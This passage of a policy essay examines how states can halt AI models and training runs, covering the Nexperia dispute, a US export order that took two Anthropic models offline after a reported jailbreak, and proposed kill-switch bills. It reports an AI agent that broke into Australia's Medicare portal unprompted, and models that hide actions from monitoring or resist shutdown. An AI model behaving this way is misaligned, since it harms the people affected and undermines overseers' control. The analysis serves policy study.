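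The Dutch head office and the Chinese units were also in conflict. A few weeks after the order, the head office stopped sending wafers to China. John Chang, who runs the Chinese business, later said that his plant had orders and customers but nothing to work on, and that it had lost access to company systems and data. His account appears in *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), on a Chinese state website.

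Talks between the United States and China brought the first relief from the shortage. On 1 November the two countries announced an arrangement that let companies apply for exemptions from the Chinese export controls. Chips began to leave China again, and Dutch officials held talks there later that month. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order, seven weeks after issuing it. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called the suspension a constructive step and the Chinese measures a show of goodwill.

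Karremans wrote that he could suspend the order partly because the court's measures were still in force. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites. China therefore got the minister to give up his veto, but Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia and was still demanding it in November 2026.

### One company becomes two

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation of Nexperia and kept its measures in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal says in *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* that a rift between the company's Chinese divisions and those in Europe and Southeast Asia had severely disrupted production. Sterling and Meijer reported for Reuters the same day that carmakers were still short of chips.

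The Chinese units bought wafers from Chinese suppliers instead. In August 2026 Chang said that local production was close to 100% and that his business had shipped more than 40 billion chips in eleven months. If the Dongguan plant had really handled 70% of the group's 110 billion products a year, it would have shipped about 70 billion in eleven months at its old rate. On that assumption, the Chinese business averaged a little over half its old volume, though it may have been doing better by the end.

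Without its Chinese units, Nexperia added capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hired outside manufacturers. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $389 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). That was about three-quarters of its quarterly average in 2024.

Karremans had argued that Europe was safer if the European and Asian factories needed each other. His order may well have kept the wafer factories in Europe, but the dispute that followed led each half of the company to build replacements for the other.

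Nexperia recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025 after it lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech lost 406 million yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with a profit of 474 million yuan a year earlier, and said it might bring a claim under an investment treaty. The Dutch state already faced a demand for €8 billion in damages.

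Each side has also gone to court in its own country. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, as well as Nexperia's shares in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of the Chinese units in Amsterdam for $2 billion, accusing them of building a rival supply chain.

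On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber told Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in the Dongguan lawsuit and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports fines for breaching most of these obligations of €5 million per violation or per day, up to a total of €300 million. Wingtech replied that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China. The court can probably collect fines from whatever Wingtech owns in Europe, including the Nexperia shares, but it has no way to make the Dongguan plant follow instructions from Nexperia's head office in Nijmegen.

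The court-appointed managers are now looking for investors to take a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Wingtech says they proposed letting it keep the Chinese companies while outsiders took control of the rest, but the managers deny that they are preparing to divide the company. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November that the two parts could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

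### How far each kind of power reached

Microsoft did not need staff in India or Israel to disable an account there. American companies run about half of the data centres outside the United States, measured by investment, so an American provider could often do the same to an AI developer. Once a provider decides to lock a customer out, doing so may take only hours. Microsoft took about four days to decide in Nayara's case and seven weeks in Unit 8200's. No government had publicly ordered it to act in either case, whereas the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off two models in June 2026.

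The Dutch minister's order took effect as soon as he issued it, but it gave him power only over the company's decisions in Nijmegen and its European factories. A host state could control a frontier cluster more easily than Nexperia, because the chips are usually at one site or a few. If all the clusters used for a run were in the Netherlands, a Dutch order could stop the training, but the developer's home state could still retaliate against Dutch companies that had nothing to do with the run, just as China's export controls hurt carmakers outside the Nexperia dispute.

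The targets also took different amounts of time to replace what they had lost. Nayara had temporary email within days, and Unit 8200 apparently needed only days to move its recordings. Nexperia's Chinese business took most of a year to replace European wafers. An AI developer that loses a foreign cluster could copy its checkpoints in days, but would probably need longer to find another cluster.

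## The United States orders Anthropic to cut off two models, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government told the American AI developer Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within five hours Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, including Americans. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Microsoft had cut off Nayara and Unit 8200 without any public order, so Anthropic's case is a better test of what a developer's home state can do.

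### Two versions of one model

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and block those that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair flaws in their own software.

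Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the government had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that officials approved a list of 111 organisations for Glasswing, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

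On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the scheme was voluntary and that the order expressly created no licensing requirement.

### From a phone call to a withdrawal

On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and provides some of its computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

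On Friday officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes three calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about half a dozen senior officials. Amodei argued that the flaw was narrow. The officials had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had proof. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. Washington time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic let the deadline pass.

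A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Amodei called him that night after realising that the models would have to go offline altogether, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., nine hours after the ultimatum.

### How a rule about foreigners reached everyone

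Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or releasing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. The rule covered many of Anthropic's own employees, as well as foreigners living in the United States who were not permanent residents.

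Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and the order took effect at once, so the only safe way to comply was to switch the models off for everybody. Lutnick's reply to Amodei suggests the government understood this, though the account of that reply comes from a single anonymous official.

Because Lutnick addressed his order to Anthropic, he did not need to know which data centres were running the models. Anthropic could cut off access everywhere, including for customers who reached Fable 5 through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Lutnick needed only Anthropic to comply, whereas Britain in 1914 needed censors in each cable station to control Western Union's traffic.

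The case doesn't show how a foreign host state would react to such an order, because no other government had to decide whether to let a data centre in its territory comply. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the leading American developers typically keep their weights on servers in the United States.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data, which it could use to apply a future order only to foreigners. The US government might find such an order easier to keep in force, because American customers would have less reason to complain.

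### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the American system of export licences. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for particular transactions as soon as the company receives it. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need other departments' formal approval, S&P Global reports.

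Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence use by listed countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this odd and adds that he did not explain which military uses the models made possible. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked him for the factual basis and whether he had skipped the consultation the law requires.

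The order also depended on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in California who gives a foreign colleague there the design of a controlled chip has legally exported it.

But people who use Fable 5 only send questions and receive answers, and never see its weights or source code. The bureau has previously said that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. The deemed-export rule also excludes compiled software, although a skilled person can work back from it to the source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes the bill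 as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover remote access.

The government could answer that access may give away part of the technology, because foreign developers can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the replies, a practice called distillation. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they help people build tools for cyberattacks. That argument would more easily justify requiring a licence for dangerous answers than banning all use. The export lawyer Loveless defends the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software.

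Model weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration wrote a rule to control them, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. In any case, Anthropic was not sending its weights to users.

Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible, while Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view seems stronger for ordinary users, but Anthropic negotiated instead of testing it in court. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which left the court little time to act.

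### Two accounts of the flaw

The day after the order, White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that could make Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Another official told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway.

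Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to every company would prevent the release of any new frontier model. It also said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

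Anthropic then tested other models on the same examples, and several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. These are Anthropic's own tests, but it also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who thought the government's reaction was out of line with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

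On the published evidence, this jailbreak gave attackers very little. Officials may have been worried about what the next one would give them, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. A person familiar with the decision told Semafor that it was partly due to suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which it has not published.

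### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body for AI, rejected Anthropic's first changes. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

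On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 18 days without public access. Anthropic was still negotiating over access for the other Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad.

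In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so they could test each model and its safeguards before release. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a common security standard for the industry. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

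Anthropic had therefore committed to much of what the 2 June executive order had only invited developers to do. Kessler told Congress that developers who did not cooperate now knew the government had other tools. OpenAI reportedly staggered the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request.

### Training could continue

Lutnick restricted access to two finished models but did not order Anthropic to stop training, and the weights stayed on the same servers. Anthropic's other models remained on sale. The letter did not forbid Anthropic's American employees to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in-house, though its foreign employees lost that right for two weeks. By September the company had a successor, Mythos 5.1.

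A similar letter about a half-trained model could slow its training by keeping foreign engineers away from it, perhaps badly if they made up enough of the team. But the remaining staff could lawfully continue, because the export rules cover the transfer of technology, not the computation that produces it. Members of Congress have since proposed laws that would create a specific power to halt training or use.

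### If the developer had been unwilling, or foreign

Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, but it complied only when the request became a legal order with penalties attached. It also had a lot to lose, having recently filed for a stock market listing after investors valued it at $965 billion. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) argues that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the listing.

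If Anthropic had defied the letter, the government could have turned to the American cloud companies that supply Anthropic's computing. The United States was also the host state, so it could have sent officials into the data centres as a last resort. Anthropic could have obeyed and sued, as it had over the Pentagon's blacklisting. A federal judge ruled for Anthropic in that dispute on 27 August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but by then it had lasted months. If Anthropic had sued over the export order, Fable 5 would have stayed offline far longer than 18 days unless a judge had quickly suspended the order.

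Such an order would have been less of a threat to a foreign developer. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 could do everything in Amazon's report, but it comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose executives and offices are beyond Lutnick's reach. Washington could order American cloud companies to drop a foreign developer, or refuse it chips, but neither step would withdraw a model already running on the developer's own computers in its home country.

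Other governments faced the same limits with Anthropic. France or Britain could perhaps have banned Fable 5 at home, but neither could have forced Anthropic to take it offline in the United States.

### Customers and governments abroad

Legion told the court that its Canadian teams' loss of access had badly affected its business. Most customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or to another company's model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to search their software for tools that still called the two withdrawn models. Cyber defenders in allied countries had a harder time replacing Mythos 5, because no other model on sale was as good at finding software flaws.

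The European Commission said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, wrote that Europe was "not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). Politicians as politically different as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands called for Europe to build up its own AI (Shamir, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026). Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions, apparently without success.

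The British government's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. In the House of Lords on 16 June, one peer said the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards and that Anthropic had released them anyway. He wanted the institute to have the legal power to delay such launches. Another peer called for a British model. The minister said only that Britain was in touch with the US government and monitoring the situation, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Testing let Britain learn about the models early but gave it no say in their release or withdrawal.

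A paper from the University of Surrey later urged Britain to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments rather than rely on commercial contracts. The United States had wanted similar guarantees from Japan over the cables at Yap in 1922. In September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic did not give the British institute its newest model to test, and British officials worried that American technology companies were becoming more protectionist.

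## Laws that would let a government stop training or use

In June 2026, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cut off users' access to two finished Anthropic models but did not stop the company from training the next one. Six weeks later, on 23 July, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would explicitly empower officials to act against a dangerous model, though only one of them clearly covers training.

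Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, covers emergency orders. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would also require developers to maintain the technical means to shut a model down.

### The two American bills

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
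|---|---|---|
| Official who can issue an order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Trigger | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | An incident that has already happened, such as a model hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Training | Yes | Not named |
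| Developer's in-house use | Yes | Unclear |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit |
| Appeal | Hearing inside the department; a federal court only after a final order | Reconsideration by the department; a federal appeals court |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to ten years in prison for wilful violations | Up to $20 million per day |
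| Checks on compliance | None in section 8 | Audit, on-site inspection or other forensic review |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could start by issuing a provisional order, based only on a preliminary judgement that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the department would have 30 days to hold it and decide. To keep the order in force, the Secretary would have to publish a written finding and issue a final order.

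No court could suspend a provisional order, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The order would expire after 45 days, and the Secretary could not renew it without materially different facts. Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 18 days in June, so one provisional order could have covered the whole shutdown. A company in Anthropic's position would have argued its case before an official of the department that had shut it down. Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for the president or any agency to limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An export-control letter like Lutnick's would be unenforceable if officials gave that reason, but they could probably still send one if their main concern was something else, such as Chinese spying.

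The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer could argue that a run still below that threshold has not yet produced a frontier model and cannot be stopped. The largest run known in mid-2026, xAI's Grok 4, used about five times as much and would have crossed the threshold about a fifth of the way through. The Secretary could answer that the order covers the "development" of a frontier model, and that the bill counts a company as a frontier developer once it has started training one. The Secretary's reading seems better, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill.

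The government would also have to learn about the risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire licensed outside auditors, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. A smaller developer could train a frontier model without such an auditor.

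Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would have to wait for an incident before acting, but it could be minor. A model that pursued a goal its developer did not intend, or interfered with an instruction to shut down, would be enough even if nobody had been hurt. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order the company to stop running the model, cut off its users or shut it down. The company would have to preserve the weights and confirm that it had complied, and the department would have to verify this. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days.

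The bill contains no rule for lifting an order. It also applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from the kind of AI it covers, so a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything would be exempt.

Neither bill has become law. PolicyRisk's page on the *AI Kill Switch Act* lists it as in committee. The FRONTIER Act is probably among the bills covered in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), since one of them would impose reporting and outside-audit duties on developers of advanced AI. Saxena reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That month, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, failed to advance a similar bill, his AI Emergency Button Act, in the Senate (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). He had asked for unanimous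 consent, which a single objection defeats.

The White House has not pushed for such a power either. Before President Trump's order of 2 June, the administration considered mandatory reviews of new models but dropped the idea (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). The order made reviews voluntary, and Trump still put off signing it because he did not want to hinder America's lead over China. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

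### One run in Abu Dhabi, tried under each bill

A hypothetical developer in San Francisco trains a model in Abu Dhabi. An Emirati company owns the chips and runs the data centre, and the developer's engineers log in from California. In the seventh week, after the run has passed 10²⁶ FLOP, the engineers discover that the partly trained model gives expert help with a biological weapon.

If the FRONTIER Act were law, the Secretary could serve an order on the developer's San Francisco office, and it would take effect at once. The engineers could stop the run from their desks. They could not lawfully restart it from a checkpoint on another cluster, because the order would apply to any model made by modifying the same weights. The order would also bind anyone who knew about it and helped the developer break it, which could include the Emirati operator. The US government could collect a fine from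 that operator only if it had property within reach of American courts. That limit would hardly matter as long as the developer obeyed, because the operator would have the chips but not the team that knew how to train the model.

The checkpoints would be a bigger worry. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment and internal use, but that list does not include storage, even though the bill's definition of catastrophic risk does. The order could require better security before work resumes, and the developer might move its files back to the United States to comply. Section 8 would not let American officials remove the copies in Abu Dhabi themselves.

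A developer could also argue that the law does not apply abroad. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) the Supreme Court held that a general mention of foreign commerce does not overcome the presumption. The FRONTIER Act has only such a general mention. The government would reply that it was regulating decisions made in San Francisco. The question is not settled, but the government's case looks stronger, because the company, its managers and the people with the passwords are all in the United States.

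Fines alone might not persuade a determined developer to obey an order. Defying one for 90 days could cost $900 million if each day counted as one violation, while a single large data center campus costs tens of billions. The threat of prison for executives would probably be more effective.

The AI Kill Switch Act would be of little use in this example, because a bad test result is not an incident. If the model had instead been hiding its actions from the developer's monitoring software, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. A government lawyer might argue that shutting down a half-trained model includes stopping its training, particularly as the bill says only what an order "may include". The developer would answer that the bill names running the model and giving access to it, but not training it. The department could inspect the site in Abu Dhabi only with Emirati agreement,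 since the bill allows investigations abroad only where other applicable law permits them.

A French developer that sells to American customers operates in foreign commerce, so the Commerce Secretary could order it to stop a training run. The department could fine the developer's American subsidiary and pursue its American revenue. But the engineers would be in Paris, and their managers would ask the French government before obeying. A developer with a large American business might well comply, much as Microsoft applied European sanctions in India without an order from the EU.

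A Chinese developer with no customers, staff or assets in the United States could ignore the order and lose nothing. The US government would then have to rely on the other companies involved. An American company that owned the chips or ran the data centre could not legally keep helping with the run once it knew of the order. If the owner and operator were both Emirati, the Secretary could only ask the government in Abu Dhabi for help.

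### What the president can already do

The US president can already interfere with some foreign training runs under existing law. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay by the American AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two such powers. One is export control, which covers advanced chips and the technology behind them. It was the basis for the June order to Anthropic, and the chip rule of November 2026 uses it against data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. The other is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Once the president has declared an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, this law lets him block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

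IEEPA would probably work better against the run in Abu Dhabi than against one in Indiana, because the San Francisco developer pays an Emirati company for computing, and the president could block that foreign transaction. A run by an American company on American chips in an American building might involve no such transaction. The president would still have to explain why the threat came from abroad when the dangerous model was American. Blocking payment would also be slower than stopping the run directly, since an operator already paid for a few months could keep the machines on.

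Courts have also limited how the government can use IEEPA. The law exempts informational materials, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block Trump's attempt to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. A developer might claim that a model's answers, or even its weights, are informational materials too. The Supreme Court's more recent ruling against Trump's tariffs is a weaker precedent for limiting restrictions on AI. Redwood Research argues that tariffs are taxes, whereas blocking a transaction is the kind of restriction the law was written for.

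### Could a developer leave?

A developer that disliked American orders might try to move its whole business to another country. Redwood Research thinks the president could easily prevent this, and probably would. To escape US control, the company would have to move its chips, staff, money and technology. Taking controlled chips out of the country is an export even if nobody sells them, so the company would need permission. The president could also use IEEPA to freeze the money and block the transfer of weights. None of this needs a vote in Congress, and violating export controls or IEEPA orders can lead to prison.

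The company also could not relocate secretly. Smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier developer would have to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of employees. It could abandon its chips and start again with new ones, but the US government could press chip makers not to sell to it by threatening to cut off their access to American equipment and software. Any international bank that wanted to do business in the United States would also have to refuse to serve the company.

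I find this convincing for a sudden departure, and much less so for a gradual one.

A developer can move abroad gradually by putting each new cluster in another country, with a licence for every shipment of chips, while keeping its headquarters in California. To stop this, the US government would have to notice the move and decide to object. Redwood Research expects a backlash against gradual moves too. But an Emirati company is already building a cluster for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi with US government support, and the administration has relaxed other limits on chip exports.

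Smuggling could probably supply enough chips for a very large training run. A whole company may need millions of chips, but such a run needs perhaps 200,000, and smugglers probably brought at least that much computing power into China by the end of 2025. A model's weights are even easier to move. Sending them abroad would be a crime, and Redwood Research points out that a powerful model appearing without a training run would look suspicious, but by then the copy would already be abroad.

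The essay's prediction about political will is harder to judge, because no frontier developer has tried to leave. The argument does support the view that an American developer will probably stay within reach of American orders for some years. That would help the United States halt training only if it enacted a power to do so, which it has not yet done. The argument does not apply to developers that were never American.

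### The European Union

The AI Act, in force since 2024, already gives the EU the power to take a model off the market. It has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". That threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

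The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. Under Article 93 it can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

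In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus. They would mainly postpone the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, and would not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based and wherever it trained the model. If the San Francisco developer meant to sell its Abu Dhabi model in Europe, it would have to tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would pass the threshold. The Commission might hear about the run before it ended.

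The European Commission could do little with the information. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Commission's powers under Article 93 concern a model's availability in Europe. The developer could finish the run, use the model in-house and sell it outside Europe. A recall also could not reach weights the developer had already published.

The Commission has some indirect leverage, because a developer with many European customers would hesitate to finish a model it could not sell to them. If the cluster were in Europe, the host state could go further under its own laws, though it might have to improvise, as the Dutch minister did when he used a 1952 law on shortages of goods against Nexperia.

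### China

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Like the EU's rules, China's exclude research and development that has not reached the public, so they contain no express power to stop a training run.

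The Chinese government depends much less on having the exact power written down. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the internet regulator opened a security review, stopped Didi from registering new users and told app stores to remove its app. Existing users could still book rides. The app returned to stores in January 2023, after Didi had paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan and left the New York exchange.

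When a Chinese developer trains in China, its managers, staff, chips and electricity supply are all there, so Beijing could stop the run as quickly as any government could. If the same developer trained in Abu Dhabi, Beijing could still give orders to its head office, and anyone there who refused would risk their company and their career in China.

Moving a company's headquarters may not remove that risk. Manus, a company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to be bought by the American company Meta. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the two companies to undo the deal. Redwood Research's argument about American developers may therefore apply at least as strongly to Chinese ones.

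Beijing could use these powers, but it has not publicly used them to stop a frontier training run on safety grounds. They would also come too late for many finished models, because Chinese developers often publish the weights.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

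Australia was the victim but had almost no power over the model. OpenAI is American, and Australia has no publicly known large concentration of AI chips. Australian computer-crime law can apply to an attack from abroad that has effects in Australia, but prosecutors would need to show that a person intended the attack, and here the model acted without being told to. The government could restrict OpenAI's products in Australia, which would punish the company but leave the model running in the United States.

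Its other option was to ask Washington. Neither American bill would have helped much, even if it had been law. The FRONTIER Act requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, far more than a breach with minor effects would cause, although the bill does not say that the casualties have to be American. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, argues that the bill would let officials see much more than they could act on. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if it hurt nobody, but the reports would go to American officials.

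The AI Kill Switch Act has a lower threshold, but it excludes incidents during structured testing. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes that year's break-ins as the work of agents under test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. The department could reply that an incident no longer counts as testing once the agent is inside a foreign government's website. That seems right, but the bill does not define structured testing.

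On 25 September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models without being ordered to, and three days later it said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. By then more than two months had passed since the breach. Lau and colleagues also report that subscribers had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' calls to slow down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. A legal order to halt would at least protect a company from that accusation.

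On 29 September the leading American AI companies signed an accord with Trump promising internal controls and outside auditors. Australia was not a party to it. Florida was asking for OpenAI to be barred from developing new models without independent safeguards, which it could do because it is part of the country where OpenAI has its headquarters.

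## Chinese developers on American chips in Southeast Asia

A Chinese developer with no business in the United States could ignore an American order to stop training. But it may well be training on American chips, some of them in Southeast Asian data centres whose operators need American permission to buy more. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese internet company Alibaba in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The data centre belongs to YTL, a Malaysian group.

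For a run in that building, Malaysia is the host state, China is the developer's home state, and the operator has a home state too. Each of these governments can give orders to somebody who can stop the machines. The United States, the supplier state, has nobody on site, so it acts through its chip licences.

### Why Chinese companies could rent

After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, Chinese companies could still buy them through branches in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ended this on 17 November 2023. Since then, sellers have needed a licence to supply such chips to any company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent's headquarters in China, even if the buyer itself is in another country. The requirement also covers companies headquartered in Macau and the other countries under American arms embargoes.

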